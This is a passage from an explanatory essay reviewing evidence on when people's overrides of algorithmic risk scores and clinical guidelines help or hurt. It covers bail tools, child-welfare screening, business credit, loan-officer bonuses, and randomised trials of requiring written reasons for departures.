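Some judges therefore probably have aims that the law doesn't allow. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm at the job the law gives them still stands, but there is less reason to think they did worse because they misjudged people.

A much lower estimate comes from New York City, where Ashesh Rambachan found that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The two results don't conflict, because Rambachan's figure is a minimum and concerns judges' predictions in general, not how their overrides compare with a tool.

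### A trial that favoured the judge

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. A judge choosing between cash bail and release on a signature saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in a random half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives interim results for 1,891 cases from the trial, with new crime as the outcome. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Always following the tool's recommendation would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than the judge did.

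Randomisation solves part of the missing-outcome problem. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants, and 750 in each would commit no crime if released on a signature. Nobody can tell which of the people on cash bail belong to the 750. But if 600 people in one half are released on a signature and commit no crime, then the other 150 harmless people in that half must have received cash bail. If 580 are in the other half, then 170 harmless people there must have received it. The difference would still be 20 if each half had 800 harmless defendants instead of 750, so researchers can calculate it without knowing how many defendants are harmless.

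Evaluating the tool alone is harder, because no defendants had their cases decided by the tool alone. When the judge imposed cash bail on someone the tool would have released, we don't know what would have happened without it. The researchers could therefore calculate only a range for the tool's errors. That range showed that the tool would impose more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, but it showed no clear difference in how many people each would release who then committed a crime. The researchers also gave the facts the tool uses to Llama 3, a language model that is weak by current standards, and it was also harsher than the judge.

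Much of the apparent conflict with the mid-Atlantic study comes from the choice of comparison. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did. The Wisconsin researchers tested the tool's recommendations as they stood, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool can be good at ranking defendants by risk and still recommend too much bail. A court could fix that by moving the cut-off instead of relying on judges to override the tool case by case, but until it does, lenient overrides may be useful.

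The Wisconsin result also depends on how bad one thinks each error is. The judge clearly beat the tool only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Many people would consider the new crime worse, and with that weighting the data do not show that either the judge or the tool did better.

### Screeners who saw the wrong score

In these bail studies, the tool worked as designed. A software fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool let researchers test whether staff notice when a score is wrong, an experiment they could not ethically have set up. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with earlier reports could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen between August 2016 and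 December 2017. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the flag that made investigation the default.

Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They therefore overrode mistaken flags more often (43%) than flags in general (34%), even though each of these overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Families whose correct score was high enough to trigger the flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Later decisions supported the screeners' judgment. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the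 county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the others.

This is good evidence that people can catch a tool's mistakes, but it doesn't show that screeners could improve on a score that was working properly. Staff could look up a family's true history in the county's own records, so they had the facts missing from the score. Many had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

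Staff also missed some errors. They still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families, compared with about 45% of families overall, although some of those families had correct scores only just below the cut-off. Further down the scale, staff showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high. By contrast, an earlier Maryland study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. People may be best at catching the errors they already worry about. A child-welfare screener worries about missing an abused child, so she notices a score that looks too low.

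### Hiring managers and doctors

Overrides have done badly in some other fields too. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied employers that used a test to rate job applicants but let managers decide whom to hire. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers who often overrode the test made worse hires overall. If managers had mostly been acting on good private information, those who overrode the test most should have hired better people. Some of their overrides may still have been excellent, since the result describes each manager's hires as a whole.

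In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found something similar among doctors treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. Guidelines help these doctors decide who should take blood thinners. Measurable differences in how much patients benefit from treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and many doctors made decisions that were no better than random. Some departures may still have been justified, because a doctor may know that a patient often falls or forgets to take pills, and such facts can be missing from the data.

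Other medical evidence is more favourable to discretion. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't fit and use that knowledge most carefully for their own families, or they may be overconfident in their own judgment. The difference in behaviour can't show which explanation is right. Angelova and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an algorithm's predictions made radiologists more likely to decide correctly, on average, only when they also received information about the patient's context.

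### Lenders with more room to deviate

The strongest evidence that overrides can help comes from lending. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 428 suppliers that sell to other businesses on credit. All subscribed to Credit2B, which uses a neural network to score each customer from 0 to 100 on the likelihood of paying on time, and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, a random half got an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, with instructions to use it to add their expertise and private information.

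Suppliers in the other half could still override the recommendation, but it was often harder. Some needed a senior manager's approval, and most used the service's report in their paperwork for approving credit. Moving the slider changed the report, so a supplier who used it could deviate and still have the right document on file. The trial therefore compared easy overrides with harder ones, not with strictly following the model.

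After the slider arrived, the gap between recommended and actual credit grew 18% more in the slider group than in the control group. These suppliers made large increases for some customers and smaller cuts for others, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, their customers' payment defaults fell by 13% more than the control group's. "Default" here includes any bill that went from current to as little as one day late, a much milder event than a failed bank loan. But the slider group also sent fewer bills to debt collectors.

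The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, the customers a model is least likely to have good data on. Suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it on public companies or on private companies with social media accounts. We would expect this pattern if suppliers were adding real private information.

For customers that many suppliers were competing over, the slider made payment worse. This may have been a deliberate trade-off, since a supplier might reasonably accept some late payments to win a large customer, and the slider group's total orders grew 68% more than the control group's. An override can look like a mistake if researchers measure only the harm that the rule predicts.

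Costello and colleagues did not register their subgroups in advance, the follow-up was short, and Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board. The overall result is more reliable than the subgroup results because it rests directly on the randomisation. Making overrides easier seems to have helped here, which is a reason not to assume that making them harder always improves decisions.

### Paying loan officers by volume

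Suppliers who extend credit bear the loss if a customer doesn't pay, but a bank's loan officer usually doesn't, so a bonus can change what the officer does with private information. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a pilot scheme at one of the largest American banks. In 2005, the bank put about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division on 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount lent, and a quarter each on the number of loans and the speed of decisions.

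According to the study's July 2017 revision, these officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 24%. The bank had hoped they would find new customers, but neither the number nor the quality of applications increased. The approved loans also looked no worse on paper. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers had started to ignore unfavourable soft information, such as a worrying interview with an applicant whose accounts looked fine.

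Paying officers by volume therefore seems to have suppressed protective overrides. Under the simple model of commission, officers should also have wanted to approve people who looked bad on paper. The bank's controls may explain why they didn't. Officers had to justify any deviation from bank-wide practice, risk managers watched for local overrides, and officers became ineligible for the bonus if more than 5% of their approvals failed a later quality review. None of these controls would catch an officer who approved an applicant with good figures despite an unspoken bad feeling, and the officer would not have to explain the approval because it followed the rule.

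The bonus also made the bank's hard information less useful. External credit scores predicted default well among the other officers' loans but no longer predicted it among the bonus group's. Agarwal and Ben-David trace this partly to unusually large loans, which were outside the range of past loans the default model was based on. A rule can therefore look accurate partly because of how people have been using it, and become less accurate when they use it differently.

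Membership in the bonus group depended on which of two personnel computer systems, left over from a merger, a branch used, so it was not random. In the year before the pilot, though, the two groups' applications and loans looked alike. Agarwal and Ben-David describe an experiment with loan officers in India (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) that also found that paying for volume led to more approvals and worse loans.

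### Banning overrides

If officers' judgment is poor, or their pay distorts it, a bank can ban overrides. But if the bank still pays them for volume and they enter the data behind the score themselves, an officer could get an application that falls just short of the cut-off to pass by raising the applicant's stated income a little at a time and rerunning the score.

This bank would record an override rate of zero, but its officers would still exercise discretion by changing the data, like the pretrial officer in Virginia who revisited answers in borderline cases. This is arguably worse than an open override. A manager who sees a low-side override knows that somebody thought the score was wrong, and can check later whether the loan went bad. If an officer changes the inputs instead, the manager sees only an ordinary loan with a passing score. False entries would also corrupt the records that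 the bank uses to build its next model.

A ban on overrides is safer when staff cannot edit the inputs, as is mostly true of Allegheny's tool. But when the county's database queries returned zeros by mistake, a strict ban would have left staff with no way to act on what they could see in a family's file. A bank or agency that bans overrides needs another way for staff to report a score that is obviously wrong.

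### When overrides add value

The bail results allow a rough estimate of the effect of letting only high-skill judges override the algorithm. These judges did 1.5 points better than the algorithm, low-skill judges did 3.5 points worse, and the average was 2.4 points worse, which implies that high-skill judges handled about a fifth of the cases. If only they could override, and the others had followed the algorithm's ranking, the misconduct rate would have been about 2.7 points lower. Ending all overrides would have lowered it by 2.4 points, and letting high-skill judges keep theirs would have lowered it by only another 0.3.

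Even the 0.3-point improvement would be hard to achieve, because the court would have to know who its best judges are. The judges in the study averaged about 600 cases each, but Angelova and colleagues still consider most of the individual estimates too imprecise to rely on. The court couldn't use seniority to identify the best judges either, since experience did not predict skill.

Institutions may find it easier to identify the cases where overrides help than the people whose overrides help. Suppliers improved on Credit2B's model for customers with little public information, and Allegheny's screeners improved on scores that didn't match the family's records. An institution can often recognise both situations before a decision is made, so it could invite overrides when there is little data or an input conflicts with the file, and discourage them elsewhere. The Wisconsin researchers tried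 to learn such a policy from their data. They calculated that the judge should see the tool's advice only when the scores for missing court and new crime were both fairly high and the tool also flagged a risk of violence. The policy lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

Angelova and colleagues suggest that if the best judges get useful information from a defendant's mental health or finances, the tool's designers can try to include it, which could make some overrides unnecessary. They also propose giving judges regular feedback on defendants they released who then committed misconduct. Judges would learn which warning signs they had missed, but nothing about the people they had detained needlessly. As a result, they might simply detain more people.

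## Controlled experiments on required written reasons

Asking for a written reason costs an institution much less than a better tool or a feedback system. Researchers have tested this requirement in randomised trials, mostly in clinics, where software can display the request when a doctor places an order. In the largest antibiotic trial, the requirement clearly reduced departures from the guideline, but results for other decisions are mixed. Nearly all the trials measured the number of departures, and only a few experiments, most of them outside medicine, have tried to test whether decisions improved.

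### Antibiotics for colds and bronchitis

Viruses cause most colds, flu and bronchitis, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Guidelines therefore advise doctors not to prescribe antibiotics for these illnesses, but many do. Teaching doctors the guidelines has only a modest effect, probably because most of them already know them. So a group of American researchers tried appealing to doctors' reputations by asking them for written reasons, a method called accountable justification.

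*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) describes a software alert that asks doctors to justify antibiotic orders. When a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient with a cold, the alert displays a short summary of the guideline and a box for a free-text reason. It warns that the reason will go into the patient's record, where colleagues can read it. If the doctor leaves the box empty, the record will show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A doctor who cancels the order doesn't have to give a reason. The alert doesn't appear for patients with conditions such as heart failure or chronic lung disease, because the guideline makes exceptions for them. Those exceptions are policy overrides, so the box covers only discretionary overrides.

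Ordering an antibiotic against the guideline is a permissive override, because the guideline is meant to prevent side effects and resistant bacteria. But the doctor may see ordering it as the cautious choice, in case the patient has a bacterial infection.

Daniella Meeker and colleagues published the main trial in 2016. They randomly assigned 47 primary-care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive zero to three interventions for 18 months. One was the written reason, and another was a list of alternative treatments. The third was a monthly email comparing each clinician's prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. All the clinicians, including those in the control practices, had some training in the guideline. The table shows how often they prescribed antibiotics at visits for illnesses that don't call for them.

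| Intervention | Start of trial | Month 18 | Extra fall compared with controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written reason | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer-comparison emails | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (−0.1 to 7.8) |

The written reason had a large effect. These practices ended at 5%, compared with about 12% if they had only matched the controls' improvement. But the controls also cut their prescribing by almost half. Without a control group, the written reason would have appeared to cause the full fall of 18 points, more than twice the effect that Meeker and colleagues estimated.

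Persell and colleagues ran a pilot for this trial with 28 clinicians in one Chicago clinic and found no effect. Prescribing fell from 22.2% to 4.7% among clinicians who had to write reasons and from 29.4% to 5.9% among those who didn't. After adjustment, the odds of a prescription were almost identical in the two groups (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference). The researchers suspect that the clinicians changed their behaviour because they knew they were in a study, or that they influenced one another. They had all agreed to take part, for up to $300 a month, and they worked in the same practice.

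The pilot is too small to be strong evidence against the main trial's result. Clinicians wrote only 46 of these prescriptions during the pilot year, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.42 to 2.29, so the requirement could have more than halved the odds or more than doubled them. The pilot does show that requiring a written reason can add little when other factors have already made clinicians almost stop departing from the guideline.

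Doctors could also have avoided the alert by recording a different diagnosis, such as sinusitis, for which an antibiotic is sometimes appropriate. Persell and colleagues checked for this in the pilot and found no sign of it. Pretrial officers and caseworkers can similarly change the inputs to their tools, so tests of required reasons in those settings should check for this too.

### What happened when the prompts stopped

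Meeker's team stopped the interventions after 18 months and followed the clinicians for another year, covering 7,489 visits for these illnesses, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The rates reported in Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) start slightly higher than the month-18 figures in the original trial.

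| Intervention | When it ended | A year later | Gap from controls when it ended | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 14.2% | 11.8% | | |
| Written reason | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Peer-comparison emails | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

About four-fifths of the gap between the written-reason group and the controls had disappeared. More than a third of that change came from the controls, who kept improving without any intervention. Prescribing rose much less among clinicians who had received the emails. Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports that these clinicians still differed significantly from the controls after a year.

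The researchers suggest that the emails made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image, whereas the written reason depended on a prompt in the record system. They expect the emails' effect to fade further, according to the USC Schaeffer Center, where some of them work. If writing reasons had taught doctors to think differently about these patients, more of the effect should have lasted after the prompts ended. The rebound fits better with the idea that the prompts worked by adding effort or threatening the doctor's reputation, since both end when the prompts do.

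Jeffrey Linder, one of the researchers, said that clinics might sensibly keep the interventions permanently because they cost so little. That makes sense if the prompts keep working, but the trial lasted only 18 months. Nobody knows whether doctors would still hesitate after seeing the same prompt for five years or would just paste in a stock phrase.

### Unnecessary tests in older patients

Several of the same researchers later tried written reasons on other decisions, in a trial called BEAGLE. Persell, Petito and colleagues, in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, published the results in 2024. They randomly assigned 60 primary-care practices around Chicago, with 371 clinicians, to brief online training alone or to the same training plus alerts. The alerts concerned three kinds of care that often do older patients more harm than good:

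- PSA tests, which screen for prostate cancer, in men aged 76 or over
- urine tests without a specific reason in women aged 65 or over
- strong blood-sugar drugs for people aged 75 or over whose diabetes was already tightly controlled

Each alert described possible harms and what good doctors do. One stated that most of the health system's primary-care doctors rarely or never used PSA tests in men over 75. For the PSA and urine tests, a doctor who went ahead had to type a reason, which appeared in the patient's chart under the heading "Testing Justification". As in the antibiotic trial, leaving the box empty produced a note that the doctor had given no justification. The diabetes alert had no prompt for a reason.

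After 18 months, PSA tests were down by 8.7 per 100 patients a year relative to controls, and unspecified urine tests were down by 5.5. Both results are statistically solid but need some interpretation.

The difference in PSA testing came mainly from a rise in the control practices. Before adjustment, the rate fell from 32.0 to 28.5 in the practices with alerts and rose from 28.2 to 32.4 in the control practices. After adjustment, it fell by only 0.4 in the practices with alerts and rose by 8.2 in the controls. The trial began in September 2020, after the pandemic had disrupted routine care, so testing may have been recovering. The alerts seem to have limited an increase in testing more than they reduced existing testing.

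The urine result is weaker evidence about testing than it appears. Among women who had a urine test, the researchers counted how many had no code in their record for a symptom or other relevant reason. A doctor could therefore improve the figure by ordering the same tests and recording why. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts reduced poor documentation but not necessarily overtesting. They did find a small drop in urinalyses among all older women, of 1.0 per 100, so part of the change was probably a real reduction in testing. But because the alert asked doctors for a reason, much of its effect may well have been that they recorded more reasons.

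The trial also can't separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of the warnings and the statements about other doctors. Overtreatment of diabetes, where the alert had no box, fell by only 1.4 per 100. The drop may have been small because there was no box, or because changing a patient's established medication is a different kind of decision from skipping a test. Evidence from other studies conflicts. Persell and colleagues cite a trial that displayed plain recommendations against several kinds of care, including PSA screening, with no box and no description of harms, and found no significant reduction. They also cite a non-randomised study at veterans' clinics in Los Angeles in which a simple recommendation against PSA screening did reduce it.

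The diabetes part shows that closer compliance can cause harm. Among patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled, 22 of 782 in the practices with alerts later had very high levels, compared with 11 of 668 in the control practices. The adjusted difference was about half a patient per 100. That alert didn't require a reason, so requiring one can't have caused this harm. In the urine-testing part, the researchers found no increase in emergency care for urinary infections, so doctors who skipped tests don't seem to have missed many serious infections.

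The researchers switched off the alerts in March 2022 and followed the practices for another year. According to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025), PSA testing rose again in the practices that had had alerts but not in the control practices, and the small difference in diabetes treatment disappeared. The difference in urine testing lasted. Perhaps doctors who were used to recording a symptom kept doing so, which takes less effort than resisting a test that a patient expects.

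### Opioids and ventilators

Two other trials found no clear effect of written reasons. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 48 practices in Pennsylvania and Utah to one of four groups. The patients had new back, joint or muscle pain or headaches and had not received opioids in the past year. In every group, doctors saw a short guideline when they entered an opioid prescription. One group also had to write a reason, another received monthly emails comparing its doctors with their colleagues, and a third had both.

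Doctors prescribed opioids to 4.2% of patients in the control group, 3.6% in the written-reason group, 2.6% in the email group and 1.9% in the group with both. After adjustment, the odds ratio for the written reason was 0.74 (95% interval 0.46 to 1.18). The best estimate is that requiring a written reason reduced the odds of a prescription by about a quarter, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of more than half or a small increase. The odds ratio for the emails was 0.60 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.96), which the researchers count as a success.

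The null result has several possible explanations. The trial had less power than planned because doctors prescribed opioids to 3.1% of these patients, while the researchers had expected about 20%. The control group also saw an alert with the guideline, so the trial tested only what the box added to that alert. Finally, the committees in charge of the record systems asked the researchers not to insert a statement that the doctor had given no justification. Doctors could therefore leave the box empty without an embarrassing note in the chart, which may have removed much of the threat to their reputation.

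The alert also came late, appearing only after a doctor had chosen an opioid. Across all four groups, doctors went ahead in 394 of 447 cases (88%). They wrote 703 opioid prescriptions in total, so many seem to have gone through without a recorded alert.

It is also doubtful that the emails worked. The researchers didn't send any until several months into the trial, yet practices assigned to receive them already had an adjusted odds ratio of 0.60 before the first email. Afterwards it was 0.59, so the emails can hardly have caused the difference. These practices may simply have prescribed fewer opioids from the start, and the researchers couldn't adjust for that because their data on earlier prescribing were incomplete. The trial is therefore weak evidence that peer comparison works better than written reasons, although the antibiotic follow-up also supports that conclusion.

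A later opioid trial, AESOPS-1, tested a larger group of alerts. According to Syfrah (2020), a site that tracks clinical trials, doctors in the intervention clinics saw prompts that combined accountable justification with default settings and commitments made in advance. The trial finished in August 2023, and its investigators posted results to the public registry in March 2025. The main outcome is the total strength of the opioids each doctor prescribed per week. Because the comparison group had only online training, the trial can't separate the effect of the written reason from the effects of the defaults and commitments.

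The second null result comes from intensive care. Guidelines favour giving patients on ventilators small breaths, called low tidal volumes, to protect their lungs. Kerlin, Harhay and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging implementation of low tidal volume ventilation*, tested three changes to the record system in 12 intensive-care units with 4,412 patients. The first automatically filled in a low volume in the doctor's order. The second required a written reason from anyone who ordered a high volume. The third required a written reason from the respiratory therapist who recorded delivering a high volume. Each unit started with one of the first two changes, on a date set in advance, and added the third six months later.

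The researchers measured how much of the first 72 hours on the ventilator each patient spent at a low volume. Their estimates ranged from 47% to 58% across the combinations, with no statistically significant differences. An 11-point gap would matter to patients if it were real, but 12 units may be too few to detect it reliably. Results also varied between units. In interviews, staff suggested that this might be due to experience, relations between doctors and therapists, and what people had learned during the pandemic.

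The antibiotic trial differs from the two null trials in so many ways that it's hard to say why only the antibiotic intervention worked. Prescribing for a cold is one doctor's decision, usually about a patient who isn't seriously ill, while ventilation involves several professions over days. The opioid trial lacked the embarrassing default text, but doctors there also had very little room to improve. Based on the evidence so far, I expect the default text to matter, but no trial has tested its effect separately.

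### Whether the remaining departures were better

All these trials measured how closely clinicians followed a guideline. Each measure could improve without any improvement in the decisions themselves.

| Decision | What the researchers counted | How the figure could improve without a better decision |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Prescriptions for illnesses that don't call for them | A doctor refuses one to the rare patient who needs it |
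| PSA tests | Tests in men aged 76 or over | A doctor skips the test for a man with symptoms |
| Urine tests | Tests with no recorded reason | A doctor records a reason for the same test |
| Opioids | First prescriptions for new pain | A doctor refuses one to a patient in severe pain |
| Ventilation | Time at a low volume | Staff keep a low volume for a patient who needs more air |

How much this matters depends on how often the guideline is right. Suppose that, without the requirement, doctors would prescribe antibiotics at 12 of every 100 visits for colds and bronchitis, and that only one of those 12 patients needs them. The requirement cuts the number of prescriptions to 5. Even if the patient who needs the drug is among the 7 who no longer get it, the other 6 avoid a needless prescription. For antibiotics, fewer departures from the guideline very probably mean better decisions, unless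 missing that one infection is much worse than six needless prescriptions.

The same halving of overrides could do harm elsewhere. In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, most overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate. If requiring a written reason stopped half of them at random, it would prevent about 3 mistakes and block about 35 good decisions per 100 alerts. For kidney-function alerts, where most overrides were mistakes, it would prevent about 34 mistakes and block about 5 good decisions per 100 alerts. Risk tools in courts and child welfare are wrong about individuals far more often than a guideline against antibiotics for colds, so a fall in overrides there would be much weaker evidence that decisions had improved.

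A better trial would have reviewers judge the departures in both groups without knowing which doctors had to write a reason. The reviewers would also need to look at patients for whom the doctor followed the guideline, to find cases where departing from it would have been better. The antibiotic pilot included a check of this kind. When a patient who hadn't received an antibiotic came back within 30 days with a bacterial infection, a doctor who didn't know the treatment group read the chart and judged whether an antibiotic at the first visit might have helped.

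### Accountability in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied decision quality more directly by giving people problems with known answers and telling some of them that they will have to explain their answers. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more self-critically. It helps most when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be interested in how people reached their opinion, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

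People tend to move towards their audience's view when they know it, and to defend what they did when they have already committed themselves. Both conditions apply to the antibiotic prompt, because it appears after the doctor has chosen a drug and displays the preferred answer above the box. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, it should produce more conformity than reflection. Conformity is fine when the guideline is right, but there is little reason to expect the prompt to make doctors better at spotting exceptions.

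Researchers distinguish process accountability, where others judge the quality of a person's reasoning, from outcome accountability, where they judge the result. Much of the early laboratory work favoured process accountability, since people who expect others to judge them on results may become anxious or cling to a failing plan. But in a forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, which Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2017, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, although the second group's explanations were more useful to other people.

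A written reason is mostly a form of process accountability. The tournament's result doesn't carry over easily to bail courts, because forecasters eventually learned whether each prediction was right, while judges held accountable for outcomes answer in practice only for releases that go wrong.

Caring about an audience can also produce more overrides. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants judged a series of images and could revise an answer whenever an AI system recommended a different one. The treatment made participants more concerned about how they looked to others, and they rejected the AI's advice in favour of worse judgments of their own. They spent no more time on these choices, so they don't seem to have been thinking harder. In the antibiotic trial, a doctor looks good to colleagues by following the guideline, but somebody who thinks that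 deferring to a computer looks weak may respond to the same kind of scrutiny by overriding the computer.

Giving reasons can make choices worse even without an audience. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (average correlation 0.55), but students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less (0.11). Wilson and Schooler suggest that people write down reasons that are easy to put into words, then change their opinion to match.

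Judging jam is very different from making decisions about bail or medicine, where people are supposed to have reasons beyond personal taste. The result is most relevant to experts who rely on patterns they can't easily describe, such as a nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse. Requiring a reason could lead such an expert to replace a sound judgment with a weaker one that is easier to explain in writing.

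### Judges who write before they decide

Timing also mattered in experiments with serving Chinese judges. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) gave judges a case containing information designed to make them dislike the defendant. The information affected judges significantly less when they had to write their reasons before deciding than when they went straight to a decision.

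The reduction in bias may not have come from writing itself. In a second experiment, Liu made judges wait and deliberate before deciding, and this reduced bias about as much as writing did. If waiting works as well as writing, an institution could get the benefit without collecting written reasons, though it would lose the record. In a third experiment, Liu had judges delegate the writing, as some judges do with law clerks, and this reinforced their biases. That is a concern for arrangements like Virginia's, where pretrial staff may fill in the judge's reason for departing from a recommendation.

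With most override forms, the official decides first and then gives a reason, which is the opposite order from Liu's first experiment. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) found that judges swayed by facts they should have ignored may use a range of legal techniques to justify the result, and that they rarely reveal the real influence in their opinions. A reason written afterwards can therefore look respectable even if it had nothing to do with the decision.

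Liu's experiments measured whether an irrelevant fact changed judges' decisions, which is a closer measure of decision quality than compliance is. They didn't test whether judges became better at recognising facts that should have changed a decision. A requirement that made judges ignore everything unusual about a defendant would also have reduced the irrelevant fact's influence.

### Reasons for changing a forecast or an AI's suggestion

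An older experiment with business-style forecasts did measure accuracy. When a statistical forecast cannot account for a coming event, such as a sales promotion, a person who knows about the event can improve the forecast. But people also adjust forecasts unnecessarily. *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) compared three ways of discouraging unnecessary changes. In one, the statistical forecast stood unless the person explicitly asked to change it. In another, the person had to record a reason for the change. In the third, people entered the size of their adjustment instead of a new forecast.

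The first two methods improved both accuracy and people's use of the statistical forecast, while the third was less successful. This is some of the most direct evidence that requiring a reason can improve final decisions. Having to ask for a change also worked, which suggests that the reason itself may not be what helps. Both methods make overriding slightly harder, which should help when most overrides are unnecessary. The result might have been different in an experiment with fewer unnecessary changes.

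The clearest test with AI advice is *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students in a data-science course at an American university spent 20 minutes writing a short research proposal. The language model GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising the proposal, four sound and four flawed, as the researchers had instructed. The flaws were an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant source of data, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

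The main comparison covers 129 students. All of them had to accept or reject each suggestion, and half also had to write a brief reason each time, whichever way they decided. The requirement reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of sound ones went from 81% to 86%, a difference small enough to be chance.

If we treat each of the AI's suggestions as a recommendation, requiring written reasons raised the share that students overrode from 27% to about 37%, and the share of those overrides that were of flawed suggestions from 65% to 81%. In the clinical trials, only doctors who departed from the guideline had to write anything, but here students also had to write a sentence when they accepted the advice, so they had no incentive to go along with the AI just to avoid typing.

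The students often gave little explanation for their decisions. Many who accepted a flawed suggestion wrote little more than that it was reasonable or worth adding, and some repeated the benefits stated in the suggestion. Others rejected all the flawed suggestions with the same few words. The students were best at explaining what was wrong with the illogical reading of results, which they could check by thinking it through. Many wrote only that the change was unnecessary when the suggestion involved the irrelevant data source or the unsuitable structure.

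It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from writing reasons and how much from slowing down. Unlike Liu, Tao and colleagues didn't include a group that had to wait without writing. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who had to write took a median of almost five minutes over the eight suggestions, compared with two minutes for the others. The survey was anonymous, so concern for reputation probably doesn't explain the improvement, though students knew that a class discussion would follow.

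Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than most useful tools would produce. If only 5 in 100 had been flawed and students had rejected flawed and sound suggestions at the same rates as in the experiment, 82% of the suggestions they overrode with written reasons would have been sound. Some of those overrides might still have been sensible, since a writer can have good grounds for declining sound advice. But the experiment can't show that written reasons would make most overrides of a generally accurate tool correct.

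A trial now under way tests required written reasons with a tool more like those used in courts and child welfare. In *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a machine-learning model flags patients at elevated risk of an opioid overdose. Doctors in the intervention group must give a written reason if they start one of these patients on an opioid, prescribe a high dose, or combine an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that makes overdose more likely. They don't have to give a reason for deciding against any of these. Most of the flagged patients will presumably never overdose, so a fall in prescribing could leave many patients who would have been safe with the drug in more pain.

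## Legal duties to give reasons, and what people write

Researchers can test the effect of written reasons by requiring them in some medical practices and not in others. The effect of a legal requirement is usually hard to isolate, because a legislature that makes officials explain their overrides tends to change the rule they are overriding at the same time. Kentucky's House Bill 463, which took effect in June 2011, made both changes.

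### Kentucky's bail default

Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer people in jail. *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, tells courts to release low-risk defendants without asking for money first. Defendants either promise to return or sign a bond that they pay only if they break its terms. The same applies to moderate-risk defendants, but the judge must also consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug tests. A judge who demands money up front from a low- or moderate-risk defendant is therefore making a protective override. The law sets no default for high-risk defendants.

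Judges had to give only a brief reason for such an override. They usually set bail in a few minutes over the phone, after a pretrial officer had described the case. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a judge could override the default by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

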